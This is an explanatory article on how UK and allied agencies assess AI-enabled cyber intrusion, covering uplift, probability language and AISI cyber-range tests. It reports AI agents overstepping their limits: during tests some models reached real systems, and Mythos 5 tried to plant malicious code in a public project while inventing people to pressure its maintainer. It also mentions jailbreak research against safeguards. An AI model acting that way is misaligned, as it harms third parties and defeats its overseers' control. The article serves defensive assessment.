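# How national cybersecurity agencies assess AI-enabled cyber attacks and advise defenders

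## What is being assessed, and by whom?

National cybersecurity agencies are government bodies that warn a country's organisations about attacks on their computer systems and advise them on defence. In recent years they have also begun to assess whether artificial intelligence (AI) lets people with little training carry out cyber attacks or lets experienced attackers work faster, and how organisations such as hospitals, banks and water companies should respond. Their evidence comes from secret intelligence, laboratory tests of AI models and records of real attacks. Much of it concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

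The agencies mainly assess intrusions, in which someone gets into a computer system without permission. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in May 2025, leaves out influence operations such as propaganda campaigns. AI helps with those too, but they don't require breaking into a system.

### How an ordinary intrusion runs

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), an NCSC white paper for organisations, divides an attack into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. Security staff now more often speak of reconnaissance, initial access, lateral movement and finally theft or disruption, but the sequence of events is much the same.

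An intruder might target a company with a few hundred employees, a website and a payroll system. During reconnaissance, the intruder collects information the company exposes, such as staff names on social media, a technician's forum post that mentions which products the network runs on, and the responses of the company's machines to an automated scan. The intruder then lists the places that might be weak.

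Attackers often need little effort to get in. An employee may have picked an easily guessed password, or may type a good one into a fake website. Otherwise, attackers need a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that they can use, and an exploit, which is the code or method for using it. A vulnerability with no security fix yet is a zero-day, and somebody has to discover it before it can be used. Once the vendor issues a fix, it becomes a known vulnerability (also called an n-day), which still works against any system whose owner has not installed the fix. The flaw is then public, but attackers have to build or obtain a working exploit before owners update. The NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days. It also warned of a newer method, in which attackers manipulate an organisation's own AI software to reach the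 systems behind it.

The first machine an intruder breaks into, perhaps a receptionist's laptop, is rarely the one they want. So the intruder looks around, collects more passwords and moves to other machines in the same network, which is called lateral movement. An administrator's account is especially valuable because it gives access to most other systems. The intruder then pursues the goal of the attack, which may be to copy designs or customer records, divert payments, lock files for ransom or delete systems. A careful intruder removes the traces afterwards, or leaves a way back in and sells it.

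An attack can fail at any of these stages, so AI that helps with one does not necessarily help with the whole attack. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to do reconnaissance, find vulnerabilities and develop exploits, trick people into giving access, write basic malware and sort stolen data. That list did not include lateral movement, which the US company Anthropic named in June 2026 as one of the parts of an attack that its newest models could perform.

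### Two barriers

Two barriers have traditionally limited who gets attacked and how often. The skill barrier is the expertise a person needs to carry out an attack, and the time barrier is the hours, days or weeks that an attack, or one stage of it, takes.

Cyber attacks require different levels of skill. In its 2016 paper, the NCSC distinguished commodity tools, which anyone can find online and which are fairly simple to use, from bespoke tools, which specialists develop for a particular purpose and which may rely on zero-days. It added that bespoke tools usually become commodity tools after someone discovers their use, sometimes within a few days. Beginners could therefore attack poorly maintained systems long before chatbots existed. An agency has to find out which attacks AI lets beginners carry out that commodity tools did not.

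AI can lower the skill barrier to an attack without lowering the time barrier, and the reverse. If a model drafts exploit code in ten minutes that would have taken an expert two days, the expert saves almost two days, but a beginner who cannot tell whether the code works, or what to do once inside the network, may gain nothing. If a model instead explains every step of an attack that professionals know by heart, a beginner can do something new, but a professional is no faster. For defenders, a lower skill barrier means more attackers, some of whom will go after targets that no expert thought worth the trouble. A lower time barrier means that existing attackers reach more victims and that a company has less time to install a fix before somebody uses the flaw.

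On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were faster, more persistent and active on a larger scale, and their costs had fallen. Yet none of the weaknesses they used was new, and the agency saw no capability in the tools beyond what a typical attacker could already get. The change was mostly in how much time attacks take. The findings do not settle whether AI makes up for a lack of skill, because the agency's comparison was with a typical attacker, and a beginner may well gain more from software that strings the old techniques together.

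In 2025 the NCSC expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on commercial models and sell AI-enabled tools as a service, which would help novices, though "from a low base". If that happens, AI that makes work easier for experts would also give their customers new abilities.

### Capability, uplift and threat

Capability is what a model can do, usually under test conditions. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. Uplift also depends on the attacker's skill, so a model's capability score alone does not predict it. For example, a model working alone might solve nine of ten hacking tasks. An expert who can already solve all ten would get no uplift in tasks solved, although the work may go much faster. A beginner might solve one task alone and only four with the model, an uplift of three, because beginners often cannot judge the model's answers or make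 the right requests.

Even the definition of uplift is open to dispute. Anthropic describes it as information or advice that helps someone cause serious harm and that the person could not have got elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. Read strictly, this excludes an expert who uses a model to do in an hour what would have taken a week unaided. An agency worried about how quickly attackers can work would want to count the time saved. Measuring uplift directly is also slow, because it requires comparing people working with and without a model, whereas a capability test needs only the model. The methods are still in draft, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a document about how to evaluate uplift.

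A threat combines an attacker's capability and intent with an opportunity, meaning a weakness in the target. The NCSC noted in its 2016 paper that an organisation cannot control its attackers' capabilities or motives but can reduce its own vulnerabilities. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the agency judged AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they operate.

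Capability can grow faster than threat, because threat also depends on these other ingredients. In early November 2026 Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws. But experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported three weeks later does not contradict this, since those attackers were using old weaknesses. Horne nevertheless warned of an unprecedented number of incidents in the coming months, a forecast based on capability rather than on recorded attacks.

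Some events do not fit the scheme well. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems in security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. The models had capability and opportunity, but no criminal or hostile state had chosen the targets. The NCSC's 2025 assessment dealt with people who use AI, and a definition of threat that starts from a person's intent has no obvious place for such accidents.

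### Why the question became urgent in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public because of its hacking ability. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it had used the model to find thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of them without human steering, and concluded that the cost, effort and expertise required to find and exploit vulnerabilities had "all dropped dramatically". It gave access for defensive work to companies such as Amazon Web Services, Apple and Microsoft and, as Fortune (2026) reported, to roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*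 (2026), it extended access to about 150 more organisations. The restriction could only buy time, because Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to twelve months. A week after the expansion, Anthropic itself put one on general sale. This model, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, went only to vetted defenders. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its own most cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

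### Who does what

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its NCSC Assessment team writes its formal assessments, drawing on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. The latest, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covers the period to 2028. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises civilian government and the operators of critical national infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, health and finance whose loss would seriously harm the country, while the National Security Agency (NSA) protects the most sensitive government and military networks. The equivalent bodies elsewhere are the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre.

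All of these except CISA are signals intelligence agencies or part of one. As a result, they can observe attackers in ways that no company or university can, but outsiders cannot check some of what they rely on. The five countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which issued a joint warning about frontier AI in June 2026. Much of the agencies' work is more routine. After the Mythos announcement, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, explained the model to ordinary organisations and directed them to separate guidance for technical staff and for business leaders. It cited Anthropic for the claim that the model could find zero-days and turn them into working exploits.

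Governments test AI models themselves partly so that agencies don't have to rely on developers' claims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs frontier models through hacking tasks and measures how far they get. Its American counterpart, part of NIST, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST has recently renamed it again, and its new abbreviation is CAISSI. Both bodies depend on companies for access to unreleased models. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). It needs no such agreement for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and it has evaluated several from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. Testers examine safeguards as well as abilities.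 Anthropic reported that AISI, in a brief trial before the launch of Fable 5, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a class of forbidden behaviour. AISI and CAISI also work together, and both countries belong to a ten-member network of government bodies. The network has published shared practices and open questions for such testing, as NIST announced in *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

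AISI measures what AI models can do, and the NCSC advises defenders. AISI found that two models could solve its hardest cyber range, a simulated network for testing complete, multi-step attacks. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC responded to that result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), telling organisations to reassess their risk. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), by KBY Technologies, summarises the NCSC's advice as exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. The NCSC used its own judgement to decide what company IT departments should do about AISI's result.

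AI companies supply the models and usually decide who may use them. They also watch for misuse on their own services and publish threat reports. Governments have begun to intervene in decisions about access. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the controls ended on 30 June. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models and advance sight of its threat reports.

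Agencies have reason to want those reports but also to be careful with them. A developer profits when its model looks powerful and its safeguards look sound. It also sees little beyond its own customers, and the attackers the NCSC described in November often used cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers.

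## How does an agency turn evidence into a judgement?

The UK's NCSC has published three assessments of AI and cyber attacks, in January 2024, May 2025 and autumn 2026, using largely the same method each time. Analysts collect evidence, decide what they have to assume, and publish a short set of conclusions, most of them with a phrase such as "highly likely". The January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, is a useful example because it includes a table of how much AI would help different attackers at each stage of an attack.

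### From sources to key judgements

The NCSC's assessment team says it uses classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open-source (public) information. It does not publish which source supported which conclusion, but each can provide evidence that the others may miss. An intercepted message might show that a ransomware gang is experimenting with a chatbot, which a university could not find out. Security companies that respond to break-ins can see whether fake emails have become more convincing. Researchers can test a model under controlled conditions, though this tells them little about who is using it. The team also consults experts in government, industry and partner countries.

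The rules for weighing this material come from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for intelligence analysts across the UK government. PHIA (2025) asks analysts to consider whether their sources are complete, reliable and up to date, and whether somebody is trying to deceive them. For example, a criminal who advertises an AI tool, claiming it can break into anything, may be trying to defraud other criminals. Analysts should also compare rival explanations, include contradictory evidence where it significantly affects a conclusion, and make clear when they are relying on an assumption rather than information. They should say if their judgement has changed since the last assessment.

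It is less certain how well such rules work. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that intelligence agencies adopted many of their techniques because respected insiders recommended them, without testing whether they made judgements more accurate. In one popular technique, analysts list the evidence in rows and the competing hypotheses in columns, then mark how well each pair fits. Analysts who had learned this technique and used it on a probability task were more likely than colleagues who had not to give the parts of an event probabilities that did not add up to the probability of the whole. Comparing hypotheses may still be sensible, but following a written procedure does not guarantee a better answer.

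The NCSC puts its main conclusions at the top of the document as key judgements. According to PHIA, a judgement should contain a hypothesis, a likelihood and a time frame, so that events could prove it wrong. The first key judgement of 2024 has all three. In it, the NCSC wrote that AI would almost certainly increase the volume of cyber attacks and heighten their impact over the next two years, meaning by January 2026. Some of the other seven are less complete. For example, the NCSC wrote that the threat to 2025 came from improvements to existing techniques, but gave no likelihood. The time frames also vary, from eleven months for the judgement that more advanced uses of AI were "unlikely to be realised before 2025" to eighteen months or two years for others.

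The NCSC did not specify how large the increase would be, so a rise of 1% would satisfy even the first judgement. It suggested that growth in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had learned to use AI effectively. But attacks can also become more common because ransomware pays well, or because more companies put their systems online.

### The probability yardstick

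Phrases such as "highly likely" need definitions because people read them differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior intelligence official, learned that a policymaker was unsure what this meant, so he asked his colleagues on the board that oversaw such estimates what odds they had in mind. Mandel and Tetlock recount that the colleagues' answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance, although they had agreed on the wording. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent wrote that the analysts' duty was to decide how likely an attack was and then find words that conveyed exactly that to the reader.

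The UK addresses this problem with the probability yardstick, which ties seven phrases to ranges of probability. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists them in full. American intelligence agencies use a similar scale, which is part of *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

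| UK phrase | UK range | US phrase | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% | Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
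| Likely, or probable | About 55% to 75% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% | Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British probability ranges have gaps between them, whereas the American ones touch. A British analyst who gives something a 52% chance has no phrase for it and must move the estimate up or down, while an American analyst can call it a roughly even chance. The scales differ most around the middle. A 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one, and most people would take those for different forecasts.

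"Realistic possibility" is probably the phrase readers are most likely to misunderstand. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites Mosteller and Youtz's review of 20 studies, in which people broadly agreed on the meaning of most of the 52 expressions of probability covered, with the notable exception of "possible". Adding "realistic" may help, but a reader who skips the yardstick could still take the phrase to mean 10% or 60%.

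PHIA prefers words to figures because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and "55%" would suggest more precision than the analysts have. But a reader who sees "likely" cannot tell whether the analyst had 55% or 75% in mind. The yardstick applies to claims about the present and the past as well as forecasts. When the NCSC writes that attackers are "almost certainly" using AI already, it has not proved this but puts the chance at about 95% or more.

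Likelihood is different from confidence, which is how solid the basis for an estimate is. A weather service with a century of records might put the chance of rain on a day in May at 30% and be very sure of that figure. An analyst who has read two reports about a new criminal group might also say 30%, but change the estimate completely after reading a third report. PHIA therefore has a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence. Analysts base it on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complicated and changeable the subject is. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids its analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

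The NCSC's January 2024 assessment gives likelihoods but no confidence ratings. This omission matters in a field that changes so quickly. Four of the assessment's eight key judgements contain the words "almost certainly", but readers cannot tell whether any of them rests on many intelligence reports or only on a plausible argument.

### The uplift table of January 2024

The NCSC expected AI to help attackers unevenly. It divided them into three classes by skill and resources, and graded in a table the uplift each class would get over two years in five kinds of activity. One of these is social engineering, which the NCSC grouped with password attacks and which means manipulating people into giving away access or information, for instance with a phishing email. Another is exfiltration, which means getting stolen data out of the network and, in this assessment, also sorting through it.

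| Attacker | Reconnaissance | Social engineering | Tools (malware, exploits) | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novices:** less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) | Moderate uplift (from low base) | No uplift | Uplift |
| **Skilled groups:** capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
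| **Leading states:** highly capable state attackers | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |

The grades, from lowest to highest, are minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift. "Uplift" with no adjective ranks above "moderate uplift", though most people would guess the reverse.

Novices got the highest grade in the table, for social engineering. The NCSC reasoned that spelling mistakes and clumsy translation often reveal a phishing email, and a chatbot can write one without them. Professional criminals had less to gain because they could already write a decent email or pay somebody to do it. The NCSC added that AI would make it hard for everyone, including people who understand security, to tell whether a password reset request was genuine.

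The NCSC judged that AI would give novices "no uplift" in lateral movement. It thought AI was likely to help by making existing techniques more efficient, which is little use to somebody who doesn't know them. It expected such work to keep depending on human expertise in the near term, so any limited gain was highly likely to go to attackers who were already capable.

These two grades together explain how a large gain can leave an attacker weak. Suppose that a novice has a 10% chance of getting into a company's first machine and, once there, a 2% chance of completing the attack. The chance of doing both is 0.2%. AI-written emails raise the chance of getting in to 50%, but the novice is still lost inside the network, so the chance of a complete attack rises only to 1%. Now take an expert whose chance of getting in rises from 60% to 70%, with a 50% chance of completing the attack from there.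 The expert's overall chance rises from 30% to 35%. The novice has become five times as successful and still fails 99 times out of 100. (I.e. the base matters more than the multiple. All of these figures are invented for illustration.)

Weak attackers can still do a lot of damage if there are enough of them. A novice who tries a thousand companies would complete ten attacks instead of two, and would get into a first machine at five hundred of the companies. Other criminals may be willing to buy that access. The NCSC expected more successful break-ins to devices and accounts, and judged that novices' better access would likely contribute to ransomware attacks worldwide.

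The invented figures also show that the grades have no units. The novice gained far more in relative terms, since the chance of success multiplied by five while the expert's grew by only a sixth, but the expert gained more in absolute terms, at five percentage points against less than one. The NCSC did not say which comparison it meant, or whether an attack that takes half as long counts as uplift. The table gives both a leading state and a beginner "uplift" in exfiltration, though the state may be saving analysts' time while the beginner is recognising valuable files for the first time.

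The NCSC also did not measure the baseline. "From low base" means that novices started with little capability, but the NCSC did not say how little. It is unclear whether the grades describe the whole benefit of AI by 2026 or only the extra benefit after January 2024, because the NCSC wrote in the same assessment that attackers of every type were already using AI to some degree.

Some entries don't fit the scale. "No uplift" is missing from the key, and the tools column gives a likelihood for leading states instead of the size of the gain. The text explains the second case. The NCSC reasoned that AI could generate malware that gets past security filters, but only after training on good examples of exploits. There was a realistic possibility that the most capable states had enough malware to train such a model, so the NCSC was unsure whether these states would get any uplift.

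The table is also hard to reconcile with the text in places. The NCSC wrote that capable states and most companies selling to states would gain "moderate" uplift in social engineering and exfiltration, but the grade in the table is one step higher. And if gains in malware and exploit development would go almost entirely to attackers who were already capable, it is odd that novices got a higher grade for tools than organised criminals did. Perhaps novices would buy what they could not build, since the NCSC thought it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. Separating what novices can do with a chatbot from what they can do with an expert's product would have helped, because safeguards on chatbots directly affect only the first.

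I would read the table as a rough ranking. It is reasonably informative about where the NCSC expected AI to help most, but a hospital cannot use it to work out how many more attacks to expect.

### The assumption of no breakthrough

In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI during the two years the assessment covered. It defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as artificial general intelligence. It said the assumption needed regular review because a breakthrough could greatly affect malware and the development of zero-day exploits.

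Some of the judgements depend on this assumption more than others. Chatbots could already write convincing phishing emails in January 2024, so the forecast about social engineering did not require any new invention. The low grades for tools and lateral movement did depend on the assumption, as did the conclusion that advanced uses would highly likely remain limited to attackers with expertise, money and good training data. The argument for that conclusion would fail if a model could supply the expertise itself.

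Strictly speaking, the likelihoods therefore apply only if no breakthrough happens. The NCSC didn't say how likely that assumption was to hold, so readers have to make their own estimate. Suppose that "unlikely" meant a 30% chance of advanced uses appearing before 2025 without a breakthrough. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance of a breakthrough, and a 90% chance of advanced uses if one happened, would put the overall chance at 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 42%. On the yardstick, this changes the judgement from "unlikely" to "realistic possibility".

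Also, nobody can say exactly what would have broken the assumption. A model could be excellent at finding vulnerabilities without transforming society, and many small improvements could help attackers as much as one breakthrough. The two-year period ended in January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. By then the NCSC had already changed its wording, writing in May 2025 that "technical surprise is likely". In December 2026 it described a "major step change" in what AI can do for attackers.

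### Can readers rely on evidence they cannot see?

Classified sources give the NCSC much of its authority, but they also prevent readers from checking its work. Tech Monitor reported that when the minister Pat McFadden presented the 2025 assessment, he said the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment. The public gets the conclusions and some of the reasoning, but the 2024 text contains no references for individual judgements. PHIA does require analysts to keep a fully referenced version for audit, including evidence that contradicts a judgement.

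Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, argued that this kind of secrecy invites threat inflation, in which officials and other influential people create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Their main precedent was the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which most of the American press and Congress accepted before the 2003 invasion. They thought the debate on cyber attacks was going the same way. For example, the former White House adviser Richard Clarke and his co-author Robert Knake had blamed hackers for a 2007 power cut in Brazil, although the power company, the grid operator and the regulator had each investigated it and found that the cause was soot and dust on the insulators.

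Brito and Watkins accepted that cyber threats were real, but advised being wary when officials with access to secrets are the only source of evidence. They preferred cases like Stuxnet, the malware that many people believe a state built to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, because outside experts could examine its code and see what it did.

The failure over Iraq also helped produce the rules that analysts now follow. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed American estimate of October 2002 used expressions of confidence without explaining them. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring checks on whether agencies expressed uncertainty properly, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007.

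People can compare a judgement with events even if the evidence behind it stays secret, provided that the judgement includes a date and a likelihood, and this is the best reply to the objection. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports against events. The forecasts came from two teams in Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat that covered the Middle East and Africa, according to Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. In one example that Mandel gave in the magazine Policy Options, analysts had judged that there was a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

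The study measured calibration and discrimination. Calibration is whether the probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 80% of the things an analyst calls 80% likely come true. Discrimination is whether the analyst can tell events that will happen from those that won't. Both matter, because somebody who forecasts the average rate every time can be perfectly calibrated but useless. Mandel and Barnes found that the Canadian forecasts did very well on both, and that senior analysts showed better discrimination than junior ones. Mandel and Tetlock wrote that where analysts erred, recent studies suggested they were underconfident, giving more cautious probabilities than their record justified.

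This is good evidence that analysts who work with secrets can make accurate forecasts. It is weaker evidence about the NCSC, because the Canadians were forecasting politics, and whether a war has started is much easier to establish than whether cyber attacks have become "more impactful". The small number of judgements is also a problem. If each of the four "almost certain" key judgements of 2024 really had only an 80% chance of coming true, all four would still come true about 41% of the time, assuming they were independent (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). They overlap, so a perfect score would be even weaker evidence of the agency's accuracy.

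Outsiders also depend on the NCSC for part of the record of what happened. The NCSC itself reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, and many victims never speak publicly. Independent counts of attacks would therefore answer Brito and Watkins better than another carefully graded forecast would. But even those counts would come too late for some decisions. A company setting its security budget in January 2024 could not wait two years to find out whether the NCSC was right.

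## What do government tests of AI models show?

Outsiders can examine laboratory tests more easily than the agencies' other evidence. In January 2024, the NCSC expected AI to give even the most capable states only minimal help with lateral movement. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had taken over a fairly well-secured simulated company network without human help in tests by the UK's AISI. But nobody was defending the network, so the tests do not show whether the models could beat an active security team.

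### How AISI tests a model

AISI has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, then moved on to capture-the-flag tasks and later to cyber ranges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Scoring is simple because the model either produces the right text or doesn't. AISI sorts its tasks into four levels by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. It uses 70 of its 96 tasks to compare newer models with older ones, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

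| Level | Who could typically solve the tasks | Tasks (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with about one to three years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with three to ten years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than ten years | 8 |

AISI usually gives recent models five attempts at each task. It also caps the number of tokens a model may process in each attempt. Tokens are pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. The cap is 2.5 million tokens for the easier tasks and up to 50 million for the harder ones. It limits how long a model can keep reading, trying things and correcting its mistakes, so a model may fail either because it lacks the skill or because it runs out of tokens.

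Even an expert task tests only one skill or a few, whereas a real intruder has to connect many steps across many machines. Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI explained in a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), that capture-the-flag tasks also represent defensive monitoring poorly. So AISI built cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an organisation that runs industrial machinery. A model typically gets ten attempts at a range, with up to 100 million tokens in each. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85 at list prices.

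AISI wants to know the most a model can do, which is more than an ordinary customer would get, so its tests deliberately favour the attacker. It tells the model to attack, gives it access to the network and, as a trusted partner of the developers, can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

In the summer of 2026, AISI let models use the open internet during a range test, as it usually did, so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring,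 and it could resume most evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Results from April to December 2026

Models were already improving quickly before Mythos Preview. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put their average success rate on apprentice-level tasks at 50%, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025.

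A year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. That makes the failure weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial machinery.

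OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. It completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reported that it scored 71.4% on the hardest capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. One extra success in 35 attempts would account for that difference, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is better at hacking. GPT-5.5 also finished a reverse-engineering task, which involves working out how a program functions without its source code, in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. AISI thought an expert might need about 12 hours.

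In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones was now 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes from the new Mythos results that a model can become noticeably more capable without a new name or a public release. An agency that reassesses the threat only when a company announces a new model could miss such improvements.

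AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and automated software that looks for malicious activity. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that, unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route planted for the models to find. The models started on a machine that could reach the network, with no login details for the network, and had to gain administrative control of the research area.

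GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Headlines tended to cite the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared this attack time with the five months that people had spent building the range, a mismatch that Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out. AISI has not published a time for a human team attacking Zero Energy.

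How the models got in may matter more than how fast they did it. AISI reported that they formed and tested hypotheses about the secured services and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges. In 2024 the NCSC expected advanced uses of AI to remain limited to attackers with expertise, money and good data, partly because someone had to supply the expertise, but in these runs the models supplied it.

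On 8 December AISI published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI that anyone can download. On a new range called Doing Life, which has basic protections such as live antivirus scanning, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 2 of 10. Kimi also solved a harder version once. Neither model solved Zero Energy, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. This is a first comparison between companies on AISI's hardest range, but not a fair one, because Mythos 5 dates from June and Anthropic has stronger models.

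### How much can ten attempts prove?

Mythos Preview solved the range The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version solved it in 6 of 10 in May. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was twice as good. A model with a true success rate of 45% would quite often score either 3 or 6 out of 10.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of plausible success rates. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small samples. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 (for 95% confidence), then:

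- centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)
- half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10, the centre is (0.3 + 0.192) ÷ 1.384 = 0.356. The half-width is 1.96 × √(0.021 + 0.0096) ÷ 1.384 = 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The same calculation for 6 in 10 gives about 31% to 83%.

| Published (2026) | Model | Range | Solved | 95% interval |
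|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
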